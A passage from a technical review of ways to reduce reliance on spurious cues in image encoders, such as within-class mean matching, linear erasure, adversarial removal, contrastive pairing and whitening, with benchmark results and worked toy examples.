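| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 61.4% | 54.6% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The last column is more reliable. For the best MetaShift setting, the paper reports an average accuracy of 70.1%, below the worst-group accuracy of 79.6%. An average over groups can't be lower than the worst group, so the two figures can't describe the same network on the same test. The best settings for Colored MNIST and Waterbirds have the same problem. Even the more cautious figures still show an 18-point gain on MetaShift, and LateTVG also improved SimCLR on all five datasets.

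On Waterbirds, the encoder still learned little about birds after pruning. Its error rate for telling waterbirds from landbirds on the same background barely changed, from 44.9% to 44.6%. Backgrounds became slightly harder to distinguish, with the error rate rising from 9.4% to 13.5%. More varied pretraining data helped far more. A SimSiam encoder pretrained on ImageNet reached 79.3% worst-group accuracy.

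Pruning can also remove information that a later task needs. Hamidieh and colleagues tested LateTVG on Hard ImageNet, which has 15 classes with strong spurious cues, using both ordinary photos and photos with the object greyed out. A classifier that relies on the object should do well on the ordinary photos and badly on the greyed-out ones. The heaviest pruning lowered accuracy on the greyed-out photos from 61.6% to 50.7%, but accuracy on the ordinary photos fell about as much, from 79.5% to 68.4%. The mildest pruning was more selective in one test, lowering accuracy by 6.0 points on photos where tiles of the surroundings covered the object, compared with 1.5 points on ordinary photos.

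## What do explicit constraints on the features achieve?

Changing the views or pruning one view's encoder affects the features only indirectly. Researchers can constrain the features directly by adding a term to the loss or a step after training. If the cue has been labelled, a constraint can bring the features of different groups closer together, remove a direction that encodes the cue, or train the encoder to make the cue hard for a second network to predict. Without those labels, the usual approach is to even out the variance of the features across directions, so that none has an advantage because of its scale.

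### Matching group averages

Deng and colleagues penalize the distance between group averages within each class. If μ(c, 1) is the average feature vector of the images in class c that have the cue, and μ(c, 0) is the average of those that don't, the penalty is

(1/C) Σ_c ‖μ(c, 1) − μ(c, 0)‖² / d,

where C is the number of classes and d the number of features. They add it to the ordinary loss, usually with a weight of 20. On CelebA, one term of the sum pulls blond men and blond women together, and the other does the same for people who aren't blond. Nothing pulls the two hair colours together. An encoder that outputs the toy features b and s can therefore reduce the penalty to zero by dropping the background s and keeping the bird b.

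The averages are hard to estimate for small groups. The method computes a new average only when a batch contains at least two images from the group, and otherwise uses a stored one. If batches of 128 images were drawn at random from CelebA, only about 30% would contain two or more blond men. In the other batches, the penalty can move the features of blond women towards the stored average for blond men, but it can't move the features of blond men towards the average for blond women.

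Deng and colleagues also tried two penalties based on the overall cue direction, which is the difference between the average features of all images with the cue and all images without it. The first penalizes a small angle between the cue direction and the class direction, and the second penalizes the share of the features' variance that lies along the cue direction. The table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA in a single run.

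| Penalty | ERM | Just Train Twice | Deep Feature Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| Angle to the class direction | 37.8% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| Variance along the cue direction | 39.5% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| Distance within each class | 61.1% | 78.8% | 81.1% |

The overall direction mixes the cue with the class whenever the two are correlated. In the earlier example with averages of 0.9 and 0.1, the features encoded only the class, but both alternative penalties would be at their maximum. Reducing the variance along such a direction can destroy the features the classifier needs, which may explain the 0.6%.

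The single run is not a reliable measure of the size of the gains. Over three runs, the within-class penalty raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 43.9% to 54.6%. Learning from Failure trains one network to be biased and a second with more weight on the images that are hard for the first. With this method, the single run scored 82.8%, but the three-run average was 61.7%. The reported variation between runs is far too small to explain that gap, so the two experiments probably used different settings.

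The penalty produced its largest gain on UrbanCars, where it raised ERM's score from 56.7% to 82.7%. On Waterbirds, it raised ERM by 4.2 points, GroupDRO by 1.1 and Deep Feature Reweighting by 0.1. GroupDRO is the fairest comparison because, like the penalty, it needs a cue label for every training image. On CelebA, the penalty raised GroupDRO's score from 86.3% to 88.0%.

### New heads on the constrained features

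Deng and colleagues also froze the CelebA encoders and trained new heads. The first two columns of results give worst-group accuracy, and the third gives the accuracy of a linear probe for gender. Each cell shows the score without the penalty, then with it.

| Encoder training | Head trained on biased data | Head trained on balanced data | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 40.0% → 44.6% | 83.3% → 81.3% | 93.2% → 80.0% |
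| Just Train Twice | 36.5% → 42.2% | 81.3% → 79.6% | 93.4% → 86.6% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 42.2% → 44.4% | 80.2% → 79.8% | 91.9% → 67.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.8% → 60.0% | 80.2% → 82.6% | 90.6% → 61.4% |
| GroupDRO | 40.7% → 64.1% | 81.3% → 84.4% | 92.5% → 72.2% |

Without the penalty, a head trained on biased data did hardly better on GroupDRO's features than on ERM's, although GroupDRO's own head scored 86.3%. The penalty raised the score of the head trained on biased data by 23.4 points. It changed the scores of heads trained on balanced data by about three points at most, so the encoders kept most of their information about hair colour.

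About 61% of the people in the test set are women, so a probe that always predicted "woman" would score 61%. Using hair colour wouldn't raise this baseline, because women are the majority among both blond and non-blond people. The penalty removed about two-thirds of the gender probe's advantage over the baseline on GroupDRO's features and, on average, all of it on Learning from Failure's.

However, making gender harder to recover from the features did not reliably improve biased heads. Gender was harder to recover after Deep Feature Reweighting than after GroupDRO, but the biased head scored 44.4% after Deep Feature Reweighting and 64.1% after GroupDRO. Something besides gender probably limits these heads, possibly class imbalance. Only 15% of the training images show blond hair, so a head trained on them will tend to predict "not blond" in doubtful cases, whatever the features encode about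 gender.

The encoder can also lower the penalty without removing any information. Halving every feature cuts the penalty to a quarter, and a head with doubled weights makes the same predictions. A probe trained for a fixed number of steps may do worse on the smaller features even though they contain the same information. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on scale but did not repeat the tests with features of equal size. A feature can also have the same average with and without the cue but different distributions, as in the earlier example of a feature that was ±1 with the cue and 0 without it.

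### Further training and other tasks

The benefit mostly disappeared once the encoder could change again. After Deng and colleagues resumed ordinary training of each full network on the biased CelebA data for 30 epochs, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy fell to 42.6% without the penalty and 44.4% with it. The penalty made a large difference only with Deep Feature Reweighting, which ended at 43.7% without it and 63.5% with it, the latter with a standard deviation of 12.7 points over three runs.

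Results on another task were mixed. The researchers trained new heads on the frozen encoders to detect smiling, using biased data. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% for GroupDRO and from 74.2% to 76.9% for ERM. It lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.3% to 68.0% for Just Train Twice, and two other methods also lost accuracy. Features related to gender may help to recognise a smile, in which case suppressing them would reduce accuracy.

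Probes show that the encoders also lost information about other attributes. With GroupDRO, accuracy at detecting lipstick fell from 88.4% to 67.8%, which is unsurprising because lipstick is strongly correlated with gender. But accuracy also fell for attributes only weakly correlated with gender, by up to 9.9 points for black hair and 13.2 points for an open mouth, depending on the training method.

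The penalty worked better against an artificial cue. When Deng and colleagues added a watermark to half of ImageNet's training images, the penalty raised accuracy on a watermark test from 52.6% to 75.6% and left accuracy on clean images at 76.0%.

None of these experiments compares the penalty with other methods that constrain the features, so it is unknown whether matching averages works better than any of them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) describes the method most similar to the penalty. It uses group averages to estimate a core direction and a spurious one, then discourages reliance on the spurious one.

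### Erasing a cue with a linear formula

Erasure changes the features after training, without changing the encoder. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses cue labels to compute one linear transformation for all feature vectors. It makes the smallest change, in average squared distance, that leaves every feature uncorrelated with the cue. A linear probe trained on the transformed features to predict the cue with a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, can't achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the features. This guarantee applies to data with the same distribution as the data used to compute the transformation.

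Erasure can also remove information about the class. In the toy example with features (b, s), waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and the background matches the bird in 95% of images. The covariance with the background is 0.9 for the first feature and 1 for the second. LEACE subtracts these multiples of s from the features, so (b, s) becomes (b − 0.9s, 0).

| Group | Share of images | Features before | First feature after |
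|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 47.5% | (1, 1) | 0.1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 2.5% | (1, −1) | 1.9 |
| Landbirds on water | 2.5% | (−1, 1) | −1.9 |
| Landbirds on land | 47.5% | (−1, −1) | −0.1 |

The average is now zero on both backgrounds, as the guarantee requires, but the distance between most waterbirds and most landbirds has shrunk from 2 to 0.2. Suppose the bird feature also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Before erasure, a head that used only this feature would misclassify about 0.04% of birds. After erasure, the best linear head would misclassify 37% of birds on their usual background.

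The features still encode the background. Without noise, each group has its own value, so a nonlinear probe can identify the background perfectly. Even a threshold at zero gives the right background 95% of the time, because it separates waterbirds from landbirds. LEACE's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the loss, not accuracy. A probe trained with the logistic loss wouldn't find the threshold, because the few large values cancel out the many small ones.

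Computing the transformation on equal numbers of images from each group avoids the damage. Bird and background are then uncorrelated, and LEACE turns (b, s) into (b, 0).

Markosyan, Khachatrian and colleagues studied the features that several pretrained encoders produce on Waterbirds. They found that information about the background was hard to remove, even with full knowledge of the cue, because the features mixed it with other information. They trained a linear autoencoder to separate core, spurious and other features, and removing the spurious part improved worst-group accuracy.

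### Hiding the cue from an adversary

Adversarial removal can target nonlinear traces as well. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the cue from the features by minimizing its loss, L_cue. The encoder and head meanwhile minimize

L_label − λ·L_cue,

so the encoder learns features that help with the label but make the adversary fail. The linear layer that reduced sensitivity to cameras and compression in released encoders used a variant of this idea.

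Training makes the cue hard to recover only for the adversary used, so a different probe may still recover it. The encoder and the adversary also have opposing objectives, which can make training unstable.

As with erasure, removing a cue that is correlated with the class can also remove information about the class. If the background matches the bird in 95% of images, an encoder that outputs only the type of bird still reduces the adversary's uncertainty about the background from 1 bit to 0.29 bits. The encoder can raise the adversary's loss further only by discarding information about the bird. Training the adversary on balanced groups removes this incentive.

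### Pairing images of the same class

Contrastive training can also discourage the encoder from storing a cue. *Correct-n-Contrast* (2022) first trains an ordinary classifier and uses its predictions in place of cue labels. It then trains a second network to give similar representations to images of the same class with different predictions, and dissimilar representations to images of different classes with the same prediction. If the first classifier follows the background, the second network has to represent a waterbird on land similarly to a waterbird on water and differently from a landbird on land.

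This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 88.8%, compared with 81.1% for the best earlier method that used no group labels for the training images. The average gain over Just Train Twice was 3.6 points across four benchmarks. Like Just Train Twice, the method depends on a first network whose mistakes result from the spurious correlation. If that network classified every training image correctly, it would provide no pairs of images with the same class but different predictions.

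Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, estimate the cue from a few labelled examples instead:

1. A person labels the cue in ten images from each group.
2. A frozen CLIP encoder, or a medical version of it, computes their features. The average for each value of the cue becomes its prototype.
3. Every other training image gets the cue label of the most similar prototype.
4. A small projection head on top of the encoder learns from weighted pairs.

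The pairs also depend on an identity, which is the patient in medical images and the species in Waterbirds. For each image, the loss is

−Σₖ (αₖ/|Pₖ|) Σ log pᵢⱼ, where the inner sum runs over the images j in Pₖ.

Here pᵢⱼ is the softmax probability of picking image j as the partner of image i. The set P₁ contains images with the same class and identity as image i but a different cue, P₂ contains those that share all three, and P₃ contains those that share only the class. Their weights α are 4, 2 and 1.

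Most of the improvement comes from giving more weight to the first set, P₁. On artificial images of shapes with one or two holes, against striped or dotted backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 60.3% with equal weights, 78.5% when only the weight of P₁ was raised, and 80.7% with three different weights.

The next table compares the method with logistic regression on the original features. The chest X-ray task is to detect a collapsed lung, with medical devices as the cue. The skin task is to detect malignant lesions, with rulers as the cue.

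| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Chest X-rays, worst group | Skin lesions, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 58.1% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Logistic regression with group weights | 79.4% | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| Weighted pairs | 87.1% | 73.0% | 65.0% |

On the medical images, group weights alone account for most of the improvement. The skin result is also uncertain because the test set has only 27 malignant lesions with a ruler. If those lesions are the worst group, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about nine points. When Nadir and colleagues made 20% of the estimated cue labels wrong, the score fell to 54.7%, below that of weighted logistic regression.

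The encoder stays frozen, so anyone who reuses its original features still gets the cue. For the medical tasks, the final classifier on the projected features also used group weights, so these results don't show whether a classifier trained on biased data would rely on the cue.

### Separating content from style

Sun, Goldstein and Engelhard (2025), in *CLEAR*, need class labels but no cue labels. They train a variational autoencoder whose features have two parts, one for content and one for style. A contrastive loss groups the content parts by class. For the style parts, they reverse the roles of the pairs:

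−log [N / (N + P)].

P is the sum of exp(similarity/τ) over the other images of the same class, and N is the same sum over images of different classes. If there are two equally common classes and the style part contains no information about them, P and N are about equal and the loss is about log 2, or 0.69. If images of the same class have similar enough styles that P is three times N, the loss rises to 1.39.

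Sun and colleagues tested the method on combinations of content and style that were absent from training, such as digits in new colours. Classifiers generally performed better with its content features than with those of two older autoencoders. The method also did about as well as versions that used an extra network to limit the information shared by the content and style features, and it was simpler to train.

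The penalty removes class information from the style part but can leave the cue in the content part. If the background predicts the type of bird in training, storing it as style raises the penalty, while storing it as content helps to group images by class. The autoencoder still has to reconstruct the background, so a strong correlation could push the cue into the features that the classifier uses.

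### Why whitening helps a head

Even when the spurious cue is unknown, a constraint can remove the advantage that many cues get from their high variance. Heads tend to rely more on high-variance features, as in the four-group example, where the background had a larger scale than the bird. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) derive this tendency for a maximum-margin head in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*.

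Among all heads that give every training image a margin of at least 1, the maximum-margin head has the smallest sum of squared weights, Σ wₖ². Choose axes along which the features are uncorrelated, and let λₖ be the variance along axis k. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation gives zₖ = xₖ/√λₖ. The same head has weights vₖ = √λₖ·wₖ on these rescaled features, and the sum it minimizes becomes

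Σ vₖ²/λₖ.

Relying on a direction with a variance of 4 therefore adds a quarter as much to the sum as relying equally on one with a variance of 1. An L2 penalty on the weights creates the same preference for high-variance directions. Whitening trains the head on z instead of x, so the sum becomes Σ vₖ² and relying equally on any direction adds the same amount.

This example uses a head trained on the features 0.2b and s, where the background matches the bird 95% of the time. The head minimizes the average of (y − score)² plus 0.1 times the sum of squared weights. The comparison includes standardization, which gives each feature a variance of 1 but leaves the features correlated.

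| Preparation of the features | Head's score | Score for a waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10b + 0.74s | −0.64 |
| Standardization | 0.73b + 0.23s | 0.50 |
| Whitening | 0.91b | 0.91 |

Without whitening, the head mostly uses the background because the bird feature needs a large weight. After whitening, the head does not use the background, which adds no information once the bird is known.

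Whitening reduces the background's influence only if the background doesn't match the bird in some training images. If it matched in every image, all the features would lie on one line and whitening would only rescale that line, so the background would still count 25 times as much as the bird.

Noise in the core feature also gives the head a reason to use the cue. Holstege and colleagues analysed artificial data in which the core feature and the cue each have noise of variance σ², and the cue is multiplied by a scale γ. Let ρ be the correlation between cue and label before noise, and let ζ = 1 + σ². With more additional noise features than images, and both numbers growing, the whitened head's weights approach

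- core feature: (ζ − ρ²)/(ζ² − ρ²)
- cue, multiplied by γ: ρσ²/(ζ² − ρ²).

Neither expression contains γ, so making the cue larger no longer makes it more influential. With ρ = 0.8 and σ = 0.1, the values are 0.97 and 0.02. If σ rises to 0.5, they become 0.66 and 0.22, because the cue now helps compensate for noise in the core feature.

### Whitening on benchmarks

On Waterbirds, whitening a fine-tuned ResNet-50's features raised a linear head's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points compared with using the raw features, and by 23.6 points compared with standardizing them. Standardization therefore lowered worst-group accuracy here, unlike in the two-feature example. Whitening also significantly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Holstege and colleagues balanced the classes but used no cue labels, even to choose the strength of the L2 penalty.

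Whitening did not significantly change worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, a language dataset, although it made the head rely on directions with lower variance. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious cue is a negation word such as "not", which often appears when the sentences contradict each other. The researchers suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that it may be needed to classify some examples.

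Whitening can also improve methods that use group labels. It raised the worst-group accuracy of Deep Feature Reweighting on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. The validation set in the Waterbirds experiment had only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced sample had 52 images, far fewer than the roughly 500 that Kirichenko and colleagues used. The gain might be smaller with more data.

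When the number of images is close to the number of features, some directions have almost no variance in the sample. Whitening magnifies these directions enough that the head can use them to memorise labels, which greatly reduced accuracy in simulations. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjust the estimated variances before whitening, but the adjustment made no significant difference on the real benchmarks.

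Whitening does not remove the spurious cue from the encoder's features. It is reversible except along directions with no variance, so a probe can recover the cue as well as before. It helps by changing how the next head learns from those features.

### Evening out the features during training

Whitening can rescale a weak feature but can't restore one that the encoder never stored. Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization*, intervene while the encoder is still learning. They found that early reliance on a few dominant feature directions was associated with poor performance when spurious correlations were present. Their method encourages equal variance in every direction (a flat spectrum) without using labels. It consistently improved robustness and transfer to other tasks with both SimCLR and SimSiam. A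 related workshop paper by Ghanooni, Wagner and colleagues, *Spectral Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Spurious Features*, studies how spurious correlations affect the spectrum during training.

An experiment in the opposite direction supports the link. *Self supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization* (Park, 2024) made a network's features more correlated, so that they used fewer effective dimensions. Accuracy quickly fell on images that conflicted with the spurious correlation but stayed reasonably high on those that followed it.

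A flat spectrum leaves room for more features but doesn't determine which ones the encoder learns. As with LeJEPA's even spread, the features can still encode the cue, and the extra dimensions might hold noise. The clearest test of whether training for a flat spectrum recovers features that whitening can't would be to compare the two on the same encoder, using a balanced head to measure what each set of features contains.

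| Constraint | What it needs | Effect on the head | Effect on the features | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching averages within each class | Class and cue labels for all training images | Better worst-group accuracy; uneven gains for new biased heads | The cue is harder to recover but still present | Loses other information; most of the benefit disappears with further training |
| Linear erasure | Cue labels | A linear head's scores are uncorrelated with the cue | No feature is correlated with the cue | Can remove the class too; leaves nonlinear traces |
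| Adversarial removal | Cue labels and a second network | Can't use what has been removed | Hides what the adversary can find | Another probe may find the cue; can remove the class |
| Pairing images with different cues | Class labels and known or estimated cues | Better worst-group accuracy | Brings groups of one class together; a frozen encoder keeps the cue | Depends on good cue estimates |
| Style penalty | Class labels | Better accuracy on new combinations of content and style | Removes the class from the style part | May push a correlated cue into the content part |
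| Whitening | Features only | No preference for high-variance directions | Same information at equal scale | Little help if the cue always matches the class or has low variance |
| Flat spectrum during training | Unlabelled images | More robust heads with SimCLR and SimSiam | Spreads variance over more directions | Can keep the cue or add noise |
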